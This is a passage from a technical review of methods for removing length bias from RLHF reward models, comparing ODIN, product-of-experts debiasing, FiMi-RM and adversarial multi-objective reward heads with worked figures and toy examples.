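Training can change the direction of v freely without shrinking w. In the standard version of the technique, training also adjusts the size g, so w is protected from shrinking only if g stays away from zero.

The complete loss is

ranking loss + λ_L · (length term over winners + length term over losers) + λ_O · orthogonality term.

The team set both λ_L and λ_O to 1 and reports that this worked reasonably well without much tuning.

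Zero correlation with length is the right target only if quality and length are uncorrelated in the data. Suppose that quality and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, because good answers often need more words. A perfect measure of quality would have that same correlation with length, so the length term would penalise it. The score "quality − 0.3 × length" would meet the target, but it would always rank the shorter of two equally good answers higher. The assumption that length deserves no credit comes from the loss, since the token counts only provide the length of each answer.

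### Data, training and judges

Chen and colleagues started both the reward model and the policy from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. The preference data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that volunteers wrote and ranked. The team dropped non-English conversations. Where a prompt had k ranked answers, they used all k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so five answers gave ten comparisons. The *ODIN* preprint reports 22,065 comparisons for the reward model and 7,494 prompts for training the policy.

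The baseline was an ordinary reward model with one head, trained on the same data. For both kinds of model, the researchers tried three learning rates over three passes through the data and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy.

For the policy they used two reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer, and it trains a second network to predict the reward. ReMax does without that second network. It samples an answer y, also generates the answer ȳ that results from always taking the most probable next token, and uses the difference

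r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ)

to decide how much more or less probable to make y. Both algorithms use the KL penalty, with the original Vicuna model as the reference.

The test questions were 300 open-ended prompts from LIMA, a small instruction dataset. GPT-4 compared each of the policy's answers with one from the original Vicuna model, twice, with the order of the answers swapped. An answer won if it came out ahead at least once and tied at most once. The team summarised the results as

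win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / number of prompts.

A win score of 50 means the policy is on par with the original model. A policy that wins 45% of comparisons and loses 25% scores 70, so the score is not the percentage of comparisons won.

GPT-4 also tends to favour longer answers, so a policy could raise its win score by padding. Chen and colleagues therefore plotted every trained policy's win score against its average answer length and compared the methods by their Pareto fronts, the upper edges of each method's cloud of points. One method beats another if it has a higher win score at the same average length.

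This design needs many training runs. For PPO with the ordinary reward model, the team varied the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty, the limit on each update, a cap on the reward, and the number of answers sampled before each round of updates. The full grid has 324 combinations, although they did not finish all the runs with the weakest KL penalty. They evaluated up to three versions of the policy from each run. A front drawn through the best of many noisy results will look somewhat too high, but here that favours the baselines, because their search was larger.

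### What happened to the policies

Tuning the reinforcement learning helped only a little. A stronger KL penalty kept answers short, but win scores fell because the policy stayed close to the original model. Without a cap on the reward, a tighter limit on each update raised the win score by about 2.5 points. That difference is hard to interpret because, with 300 prompts, a single win score has a standard error of up to about 6 points. Capping the reward made the best limit harder to identify. It helped at some settings, but an aggressive cap prevented the policy from learning. Sampling more answers before each round of updates made them longer, which surprised the team.

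With ODIN's quality head as the reward, both PPO and ReMax had higher Pareto fronts than the baselines at every average length from 210 tokens up. The baselines included runs with reward caps and runs with an explicit length penalty. The original Vicuna model's answers averaged 220 tokens, and the team thought averages below 210 might be a sign of poor quality.

The length penalty is the simplest alternative to a second head. It subtracts α from the reward for each token in the response, so the policy trains on r(x, y) − α · n(y). Chen and colleagues found that it raised the Pareto front, though less than ODIN did. The largest α they tried was 0.001, which takes 0.1 off the score for every 100 tokens. How strong that is depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1 and lengths a standard deviation of 150 tokens, the baseline's correlation of 0.451 with length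 would correspond to a rise of 0.3 in the score per 100 tokens. That is three times what the penalty removes, so a stronger penalty would have made the comparison fairer.

The team also asked eight college students to compare answers from ODIN policies with answers from policies trained with the length penalty. Each of the five comparisons used 60 prompts and two policies matched by average length, at roughly 230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax and 230 and 240 for PPO. The students preferred the ODIN policy in all five, most clearly at 260 tokens.

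The size of each preference is uncertain. With 60 prompts, the standard error of the difference between the win rate and the loss rate can be as large as 13 percentage points. The paper also describes at least three ratings per sample, but eight raters judging 90 samples each would produce only 720 ratings, or 2.4 for each of the 300 samples. Raters had written guidelines to value brevity and mark down repetition, which helps whichever policy pads its answers less, even when average lengths match. Still, all five results favoured ODIN, as did GPT-4's comparisons.

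In one example from the preprint, the ODIN policy was asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9 and replied in 18 tokens that this was incorrect and that the sum is 8. The PPO policy with a length penalty made the same correction in 69 tokens, adding a remark about basic maths facts and an offer of further help.

Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Chen and colleagues tested policies at three average lengths on BBH (hard reasoning tasks), DROP (reading with arithmetic), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model in ten of the twelve comparisons, but every difference was smaller than one percentage point. ODIN's largest gain over the original Vicuna model was on TruthfulQA, from 32.7% to about 34.7%. Training with the ordinary reward model also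 raised that score, to between 33.7% and 33.9%.

These results support ODIN as a way of getting better answers at a given length, but they do not show that the quality head's scores are independent of length. A policy can improve because the reward model gives less weight to length, even if some weight remains. We have to look at the head's own scores to find out how much remains.

### How the quality head ranks long and short answers

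Chen and colleagues measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out OpenAssistant comparisons and the correlation between its scores and answer length. They also split the comparisons by whether raters chose the longer or the shorter answer. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, chosen answer shorter | Picks the longer answer |
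|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| ODIN, length term only | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% | 74% |
| ODIN, length and orthogonality terms | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

On the first two measures, the separation looks almost complete. The quality head loses less than one percentage point of accuracy, and its correlation with length nearly disappears. Rank correlations, which compare the order of the scores with the order of the lengths, also fell, from 0.422 (Kendall) and 0.338 (Spearman) for the ordinary reward model to below 0.01 for ODIN with both added terms. (Spearman's is usually larger than Kendall's on the same data, so the paper may have swapped the two labels.) Chen and colleagues see the drop in rank correlation as one reason ODIN does better than a length penalty, which can remove only a linear relation.

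The results split by length look much less like a clean separation. The quality head agreed with the raters in 82.4% of cases when they preferred the longer answer, but in only 45.4%, which is below chance, when they preferred the shorter one. This 37-point gap compares with 47.5 points for the ordinary reward model.

From these figures we can work out how often each model picks the longer answer. In the test data, the raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The quality head picks the longer answer when it is right about a longer winner and when it is wrong about a shorter one:

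0.66 × 0.824 + 0.34 × (1 − 0.454) = 0.73.

The same calculation gives 0.78 for the ordinary reward model. It assumes that all the figures are for the quality head alone on the same test pairs, and that no pair has two answers of equal length. As a check, the accuracies in the two groups imply overall accuracies of 69.8% for ODIN with both terms and 70.7% for the ordinary model. The reported values are 69.2% and 70.1%, close enough for the result to hold after rounding.

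The quality head picks the longer answer in 73% of pairs, more often than the raters did and well above the roughly 50% expected if its choices had no relation to length. The correlation with length fell from 0.451 to nearly zero, but the rate of picking the longer answer fell by only five points, from 78%. Most of that drop came from the length term. The orthogonality term contributed about one more point and reduced accuracy by 0.9 points. The team's stronger evidence for including it comes from policy training, where it produced a better Pareto front.

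A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose that the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and that raters choose the wrong answer 23% of the time, whatever its length. They will then choose the longer answer in about 66% of pairs, as in the OpenAssistant data. A head that measured quality perfectly would pick the longer answer in 80% of pairs and agree with only about 46% of the raters' choices of a shorter answer. This invented example gives a figure close to the 45.4% in the table, without any reward for length as such.

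The quality head's scores can have a correlation of −0.03 with length and still show a strong tendency to rank the longer answer first. The form of the length term may explain how. The figures don't show how much of this remaining preference for length is spurious.

### Why a correlation near zero can miss the preference

The full loss contains one length term for the winning answers and another for the losing ones. Each measures the relation between score and length across answers to different prompts. Neither measures the difference between the two answers in a pair, although the ranking loss depends only on that difference, as does the choice between two candidate answers when the policy improves.

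A small invented example shows what this allows. It has three pairs, each with its own prompt.

| Pair | Winner's length | Winner's quality score | Loser's length | Loser's quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 300 | 2.5 | 200 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 400 | 2 | 300 | 1 |

Among the winners, the score rises between 200 and 300 tokens and falls back between 300 and 400, so its correlation with length is exactly zero. The losers show the same pattern, so both length penalties on the quality head are zero. But in every pair, the answer that is 100 tokens longer scores 1 point higher.

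The same gap affects the length head. Suppose it gives the three winners scores of 3, 4 and 5 and the three losers scores of 1, 2 and 3. Within each group, its correlation with length is then 1. Yet a 200-token answer gets 3 if it won and 2 if it lost, so one point of the length head's reward is unrelated to length. If that point reflects real quality, the team loses it when they discard the length head.

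The shape of the scores in the table points to another weakness, since a Pearson correlation detects only linear relations. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) groups ODIN with methods that assume a linear relation between length and reward, and criticizes them for missing non-linear effects. The rank correlations that Chen and colleagues also report would detect any steady rise or fall, curved or straight, but not a rise followed by an equal fall, as among the three winners here.

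The example shows a gap in the loss, but it does not by itself account for the reported −0.03. If we put all six answers together, the correlation between score and length is about 0.47. A correlation over the whole test set would have revealed the problem. How clearly it does so depends on how much lengths vary from prompt to prompt. With equal numbers of winners and losers, the covariance over all answers is the average of the covariances within the two groups, plus

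(difference in average length × difference in average score) / 4.

In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 100 × 1 / 4 = 25. If the scores stay the same but the winners have 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens and the losers 100, 500 and 900, the covariance is still 25 and the longer answer still wins every pair by 1 point. But the correlation across all six answers drops to 0.14 because the lengths vary much more. A slight negative relation between length and score within the two groups would bring it to zero.

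Such a negative relation does not increase the network's ranking loss. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that the relation between a reward and a feature across a whole dataset comes partly from differences between answers to the same prompt and partly from differences between prompts. Only the first part affects the policy because, as the first section explained, adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores has no effect on it.

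An example with two prompts shows this. The first has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, which score 1 and 2. The second needs longer answers, of 300 and 400 tokens, which score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between score and length over all four answers is zero, yet the longer answer scores 1 point higher on both prompts. The lower scores on the second prompt cancel the preference for length in the overall correlation, but they don't change what the policy learns. ReMax's update, for example, subtracts the score of another answer to the same prompt, which removes any amount the two scores have in common.

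The same trick works when the loss measures winners and losers separately. Let m be the typical length of answers to a prompt and d the number of tokens by which a particular answer exceeds it. Suppose the quality score contains a · d − k · m, where a is the reward for each extra token. If m and d are unrelated within a group, the covariance of this part with length is

a · Var(d) − k · Var(m),

and it is zero when k = a · Var(d) / Var(m). For any value of a, then, the network can satisfy the length term by choosing a suitable k. If typical lengths vary as much between prompts as answers do around them, k simply equals a. Nothing in the published figures shows whether ODIN's network learned to do this. The loss permits it, and it would produce the combination in the table, a correlation near zero and a clear preference for the longer answer.

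Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy in a different method, which adjusts a finished reward model's scores by fitting a smooth curve of score against length. They applied it to five reward models. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length over all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they measured the correlation within each prompt, the four most recent models tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the adjustment. On school mathematics problems, all five adjusted models tended to score longer answers higher. The scores therefore still depended on length, in a direction that changed with the type of prompt, even though the overall correlation was close to zero.

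Lamparth and colleagues fix this measurement by subtracting each prompt's average score and average feature value before relating the two. In the three-pair example, every winner is then 50 tokens and half a point above its pair's average and every loser is the same amount below, so the correlation is 1 instead of zero. A team could build the same subtraction into ODIN's length term, or at least report the within-prompt correlation next to the overall one. They could run this check on the original ODIN reward model trained with both weights at 1, which is available on Hugging Face. Chen and Zhu also released a PPO policy trained against ODIN, whose answers to the LIMA prompts average about 230 tokens.

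Using the corrected measure as a training penalty is riskier than using it as a test. In the invented case above, the longer answer was better in 80% of pairs. If the stricter penalty made the quality head pick the longer answer only half the time, the head would rank at least 30% of the pairs wrongly.

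## A second model trained to absorb the bias

ODIN's length head can absorb length only because its developers supply a token count. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to remove length from the reward without measuring it. They trained a large reward model and a much smaller one together on the same comparisons. They expected the small model to pick up the easiest pattern in the labels, which they took to be length. After training, they discarded the small model and optimised the policy against the large one.

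### How the two models share a pair

The method is a product of experts. Each model assigns a probability to the rater's choice, and the product multiplies the two probabilities and rescales them so that the two possible outcomes add up to 1. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, this amounts to adding the models' score gaps. Write m for the main model's score for the winner minus its score for the loser, and b for the same gap in the small bias model. The combined loss is the average of

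−log σ(m + b).

Shen and colleagues write the product as softmax(log r_main + log r_bias), which, taken literally, requires positive scores. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) derives the form used above for a choice between two outcomes.

Each training step pushes m upwards with a strength of 1 − σ(m + b), which is the probability that the two models together give to the losing answer. Suppose the main model slightly prefers the winner of a pair, with m = 0.5, and the bias model has learned to add 2 points for the longer answer. The table shows how strongly training pushes the main model when the winner is longer than the loser, the same length, or shorter.

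| Winner | Bias model's gap | Combined probability of the rater's choice | Loss | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Same length | 0 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Shorter | −2 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

When the longer answer won, the bias model already predicts the label, so the main model gets about a fifth of the gradient it would get if trained alone. When the shorter answer won, it gets more than twice as much. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose labels length does not predict.

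This account assumes that the bias model already knows about length and the main model does not. Nothing in the loss guarantees that, because it depends only on the sum m + b and pushes both gaps equally hard. Shen and colleagues rely on three differences between the models to break the tie:

- The main model has 7 billion parameters and the bias model 560 million.
- The bias model has a higher learning rate. The paper describes it as typically three times the main model's, but the listed settings are 0.000008 and 0.000005, a ratio of 1.6.
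- Random noise, added to the bias model's input embeddings, blurs the meaning of the words but leaves their number unchanged.

Under simple assumptions, a higher learning rate for the second model would by itself leave the main model with less length bias than an ordinary reward model, but still a good deal. Suppose both models can read length equally well, start with no weight on it, and follow plain gradient descent. Their weights on length then grow in proportion to their learning rates. If the second model's learning rate is 3 times the main model's, the main model ends up with a quarter of the length reward. At 1.6 times, it ends up with 38%.

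Earlier versions of the method gave the bias model a more definite role. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) also train both models together, but their bias model has its own loss and receives only part of the input. For fact checking, it gets the claim without the evidence, so it cannot learn from comparing the two. On a test set that balances out cues in the claim alone, the main model's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3%, with no drop on the ordinary test set. Sanh's team give the weak model the full input but train it first and then freeze it, so the main model cannot take over what the weak one has learned. Shen and colleagues' bias model has no loss of its own and is not trained first.

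### When easy does not mean spurious

The method assumes that patterns a small model can learn are spurious, and that learning to recognize quality takes a large model. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, state this assumption and add that there is no guarantee every bias fits it.

This method works well in some classification tasks. Sanh's team used a weak model with 4 million parameters on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In 1,000 of the weak model's most confident mistakes, almost all the wrong guesses of "contradiction" involved a negation such as "not", and most of the wrong guesses of "follows" involved sentences that shared many words. Researchers had already identified both cues as spurious, but the weak model learned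 them without anyone specifying them. The team trained a 110-million-parameter model with its predicted probabilities multiplied by the weak model's. This raised the larger model's accuracy from 27% to 56% on sentence pairs that share many words but where one does not follow from the other.

Alongside this improvement, accuracy fell from 98% to 81% on pairs where the sentences shared many words and one did follow from the other, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on the ordinary test set.

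Clark and colleagues found that the method can fail badly when the small model is too good. Their small models had at most half the parameters of the large ones and did well when trained alone. When they froze a small model and trained a large one in an ensemble with it, the large model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They think the small models had learned much of the real task, so the large ones learned to avoid valid reasoning. Their own method trains the two together, with an extra loss on the small model and a constraint that pushes the two to use different information, but it consistently failed when both models were the same size.

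Raters have a good reason to reject an answer in the wrong language, and even a small model can probably detect the problem. If the bias model puts the right-language answer 3 points ahead, the push on a main model that still scores the two answers equally is only 0.05. Discarding the bias model then removes most of a legitimate reason to reject the wrong-language answer. Clark and colleagues give a similar example from questions about pictures, where the words "How many" show that the answer must be a number. They keep the small model at test time only to eliminate answers that it rates as almost impossible.

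A bias can also be too hard for the small model to learn. To reward sycophancy, a reward model has to identify what the user believes and whether the answer agrees with it. A small model reading noisy input may miss this, in which case the main model learns the bias as it would in ordinary training. In the image experiments in *Learning from Failure* (2020), a bias did harm only if it was easier to learn than the intended feature. Sycophancy can meet that condition and still be too hard for the small model, because checking whether an answer agrees with the user is often easier than checking whether it is true.

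*Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks do not learn spurious features in one phase and the intended ones in the next, and that debiasing methods that assume they do can fail completely. A faster learning rate for the bias model makes sense mainly if length is learned before the intended features, which may not be the case.

The product would not be exact even if the bias model used only length. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), from which Shen and colleagues take the idea, derives the product by assuming that the biased features and the remaining ones are independent given the label. If the winner's lead in quality tends to grow with its lead in length, adding the gaps counts some evidence twice. Joint training can correct for this only by shifting credit between the models.

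### What the main model kept

Shen and colleagues trained their reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons (HH) and on rm-static, a version of the same data. They used PPO to train policies based on BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca, which is LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions. Outputs were shorter than with an ordinary reward model in all six combinations of policy and dataset. The largest differences were for Alpaca, where average length fell from 689 to 586 on HH and from 721 to 617 on rm-static. These lengths are probably in characters, since the team capped outputs at 512 tokens.

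Human judges gave the new Alpaca policy a win rate of 57.5% against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, counting ties as half. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 59.6%. Against the starting model, before any reinforcement learning, the new policy's win rate among human judges was only 54.2%, so the ordinary PPO policy may have been no better than the starting model. The human evaluation used a limited number of samples, as the team acknowledge.

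The paper also claims higher reward scores, but its results do not support this. Five reward models scored each policy, and the new policies scored higher than ordinary PPO in 11 of 30 comparisons. Ordinary reward models give higher scores to longer answers, so lower scores for shorter answers are not necessarily a bad sign. The results for another Alpaca policy, trained on the bias model's reward alone, are harder to explain. On both datasets, the LLaMA main model scored this policy above the one trained with the paper's method (3.85 against 3.43 on rm-static). A main model free of what the bias model had learned should not give a higher score to a policy trained to exploit it. An evaluator based on GPT-J, another language model, ranked the same policy below even the starting model.

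Correlations between reward and length on HH point the same way. The main models kept most of the relation.

| Base model | Pearson, ordinary | Pearson, main model | Spearman, ordinary | Spearman, main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.393 | 0.299 | 0.387 | 0.235 |
| LLaMA | 0.277 | 0.221 | 0.263 | 0.242 |
| Alpaca | 0.177 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.135 |

The Pearson correlation fell by 16% to 24%, whereas ODIN, whose loss penalises that correlation directly, brought it close to zero.

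A test with BLOOMZ models of different sizes shows how much the bias model can absorb. At 560 million parameters, the bias model agreed with 56.4% of the raters' choices and the main model with 57.1%. At 7.1 billion, the figures were 66.7% and 67.5%. It is unclear from the paper whether the main model's size changed too. In the rm-static test data, always choosing the longer answer would be right about 58% of the time. The smallest bias model could have reached its accuracy on length alone, but the largest must have learned much more, so discarding it would also remove some of the quality signal.

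### Fitting a curve to length

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* introduces FiMi-RM, which removes the uncertainty about what the second model learns by giving it only the answer's token count as input. This fitting model has about 6,400 parameters. It turns the count into 32 sine and cosine values, passes them through a small residual network, and outputs a predicted reward. It can learn about content only where content correlates with length.

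Training has three stages, which together make one pass through 30,000 comparisons in 938 steps:

1. For 480 steps, the reward model trains on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and picks up whatever length bias the data contain.
2. For 240 steps, the reward model stays fixed while the fitting model learns a curve g from length to reward, by maximising |corr(r, g)|.
3. For the last 218 steps, the two take turns, eight steps each. The reward model minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus |corr(r, g)|, and the fitting model then looks for any relation with length that remains.

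This method uses Pearson correlation, as ODIN does, but correlates the reward with a fitted function of the token count instead of the count itself. If the fitting model is flexible enough, the function that correlates best with the reward follows the average reward at each length. Driving that correlation to zero makes the average reward the same at every length, which rules out nonlinear trends as well as linear ones.

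The curve fitted to a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens. Above that it was much flatter and in some cases declined slightly. The curve does not show how much of the rise is bias, since very short answers may also be less complete.

A flat average score across lengths, like a zero correlation, can hide a preference for length within each prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that score 1 and 2, and another has answers of 200 and 300 tokens that score 0 and 1. The average score is 1 at all three lengths, so even fitting a flexible curve would remove nothing, yet the longer answer scores higher on both prompts.

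### FiMi-RM beside ODIN

The FiMi-RM paper retrained ODIN and a fixed length penalty on the same rm-static data, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B as base models. The next table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures, given that the preferred answer was longer in 58% of test pairs.

| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, chosen answer shorter | Picks the longer answer |
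|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen | Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 64% |
| Qwen | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma | Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma | Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 66% |
| Gemma | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

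ODIN narrows the gap between the two groups of pairs, as it did in its original experiments, but only to about 20 points. FiMi-RM narrows it to 8 points with Qwen and 3 with Gemma, and its overall accuracy is at most half a point lower than ODIN's. FiMi-RM chooses the longer answer about as often as the raters did, or slightly less often. Its remaining preference for length is clearly smaller than ODIN's, though it is not possible to tell from these figures how much of either preference is spurious.

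To test how this affects outputs, the team used each reward model for best-of-8 selection and for DPO, where its scores replaced the human labels on 8,000 pairs. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval. The length-controlled win rate is an estimate that corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

| Base model | Reward model | Best-of-8: length-controlled win rate | Best-of-8: win rate | Best-of-8: average tokens | DPO: length-controlled win rate | DPO: win rate | DPO: average tokens |
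|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Ordinary | 68.3% | 73.8% | 148 | 58.6% | 61.7% | 254 |
| Qwen | Length penalty | 69.2% | 74.5% | 144 | 57.7% | 62.9% | 227 |
| Qwen | ODIN | 71.4% | 75.6% | 115 | 58.9% | 63.2% | 244 |
| Qwen | FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 76.4% | 125 | 62.2% | 67.3% | 174 |
| Gemma | Ordinary | 62.9% | 65.8% | 179 | 57.4% | 59.8% | 267 |
| Gemma | Length penalty | 62.7% | 65.6% | 158 | 57.8% | 60.0% | 250 |
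| Gemma | ODIN | 63.5% | 65.2% | 168 | 58.0% | 61.2% | 214 |
| Gemma | FiMi-RM | 66.7% | 67.8% | 123 | 59.5% | 61.6% | 189 |

FiMi-RM has the highest win rates throughout, and its length-controlled lead over ODIN ranges from 1.2 to 3.3 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a single win rate can have a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. The smaller leads could be due to chance, though all four favor FiMi-RM. After DPO, FiMi-RM also scored higher than ODIN on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations (4.82 against 4.53 with Qwen and 3.99 against 3.81 with Gemma).

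In best-of-8, the team noticed that ODIN selected fewer very long answers but mainly replaced them with medium-length ones, while FiMi-RM selected more short answers. Average length can hide this difference. With Qwen, ODIN's selections averaged 115 tokens and FiMi-RM's averaged 125, even though FiMi-RM chose more short answers.

The shape of the fitted curve suggests a reason for ODIN's preference for the middle, although the paper does not test it. Suppose length alone adds 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. For answers spread evenly between 0 and 300 tokens, the best straight line through this curve has a slope of about 0.005. Subtracting a line with that slope removes the linear relation, which is all that ODIN's length term asks for:

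| Answer length in tokens | Reward from length | Subtracted by the line | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The 100-token answer now has the advantage over both of the others.

Yet the curve accounts for only a small part of FiMi-RM's gain. With a straight line in place of the fitting model and the rest of the procedure unchanged, the length-controlled win rate in best-of-8 with Qwen was 71.7%, compared with 72.6% for the full version and 71.4% for ODIN. A polynomial gave 67.1%, below the ordinary reward model. Training everything together instead of in stages gave 71.5%. Differences of about one point, from one experiment each, are weak evidence that the bends in the curve matter for the final outputs.

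Other corrections are simpler and more cautious. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the length bias from a batch of answers that a finished reward model has already scored, so it needs no retraining. *CoLD* (2025) corrects reward models that score single steps of a mathematical solution. It combines a learned bias estimator with a fixed penalty per token, because a neural estimator can become unstable on steps much longer than those it was trained on. FiMi-RM's curve could also become unstable if a policy learned to write answers far longer than those in the training data.

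The FiMi-RM paper includes one online reinforcement learning experiment, which uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Replacing an ordinary reward model with FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.8% to 67.4% and shortened answers from 1,285 to 999 characters. This is FiMi-RM's largest gain in the paper, but the experiment did not include ODIN.

The team also question their target of zero correlation. Raters often prefer a thorough explanation to a vague one, and some users ask for detail. The fitting model receives the same token count whether the extra words answer such a request or pad the reply.

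## Labels that say what the rater was judging

A token count measures how long an answer is, but not why the rater chose it. Developers can learn this by recording which instruction the rater was following or by asking for a short reason with each choice. Two recent methods use these labels in the training loss. One trains a separate reward head for each instruction, and the other uses written reasons to split the reward into a part that the reason explains and a remainder.

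### When the prompt predicts the objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, study raters who write their own prompts and differ in what they want. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions than other users and like technical detail more. So the data contain few cases of an expert judging answers to a simple question, or a layperson judging answers to a specialised one. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, who the rater is, influences both the prompt and the preference.

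The HH comparisons, which Shen and colleagues also used, are an extreme case. In one half, raters judged the helpfulness of answers to requests for assistance. In the other, they judged the harmlessness of answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful output. A network could fit both halves by relying on a spurious feature, the type of prompt, and favouring detailed answers to ordinary requests and refusals of dangerous ones. This rule fails when we ask which of two answers to a dangerous request is more helpful, because it still picks the refusal.

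To separate the two objectives, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar pass each prompt and answer through an encoder g, which produces a shared vector z. Two heads read z, one for each objective c:

r(x, y, c) = f_c(z), with z = g(x, y).

Each comparison is labeled with the objective the rater was judging, and its Bradley-Terry loss applies only to the head for that objective. The loss never adds the two heads' scores, so there is no sum to divide between them. Developers also keep both heads and use whichever one matches their purpose.

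But the encoder can still build the faulty rule into z, where both heads will use it. The adversarial version therefore adds a third network h, the adversary, which predicts the objective from z. The full objective is

min over g, f₀, f₁ and max over h of L_R − λ · L_adv.

L_R is the Bradley-Terry loss, and L_adv is the adversary's cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability it gives to the true objective. The adversary is trained to lower L_adv and the encoder to raise it. The code reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so a single pass of gradient descent does both. The experiments set λ to 1.

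Here ρ is the share of comparisons in which the prompt type matches the rater's objective. At ρ = 0.9, an adversary that can infer the prompt type from z can reach a loss of 0.33 per answer. If z contains no information about the objective, the adversary's best loss is 0.69, so the encoder gains up to 0.36 by hiding the prompt type. That is a strong incentive, about half the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model that has learned nothing (also 0.69). At ρ = 0.5, the prompt type does not predict the objective, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding it.

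The adversary penalises anything in z that predicts the objective, even if a head needs it. Refusals are probably more common among answers to harmful prompts, so a vector that records whether an answer is a refusal would help the adversary. The harmlessness head needs that same information, as well as how dangerous the request is, because refusing a harmless question prevents no harm. The ranking loss protects such features only as far as they improve preference predictions by more than they help the adversary.

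Some evidence suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness draw on the same parts of a network. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares the neurons that matter most in a reward model trained for helpfulness with those that matter most in one trained for harmlessness. The overlap was about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random. This supports using a shared vector, but also suggests that erasing what is typical of one objective could damage the other.

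### Accuracy when prompt and objective do not match

To test the method, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar needed comparisons judged by the "wrong" objective. They took these from Siththaranjan and colleagues' augmented version of HH, which adds synthetic labels for helpfulness in the harmless half and for harmlessness in the helpful half. They used six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, each with a different ρ, from 0.5 to 1.0. All the models took fixed embeddings from Llama-3-8B as input, so the adversary could change only the small network on top.

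The single-head model receives the objective as an extra input. "Consistent" test cases pair each objective with its usual type of prompt, and "inconsistent" ones pair it with the other type.

| Share of matching training pairs (ρ) | Inconsistent: one head | Inconsistent: two heads | Inconsistent: two heads and adversary | Consistent: one head | Consistent: two heads | Consistent: two heads and adversary |
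|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

The adversary helped most at ρ = 0.8 and 0.9, where it raised accuracy on inconsistent cases by 2.7 and 2.6 points. It never lowered accuracy on consistent cases, so there is no sign that it removed much information the heads needed. Part of the gain may come from constraining a network that overfits, since the adversary still added 0.8 points at ρ = 0.5, where there is no confounding to remove.

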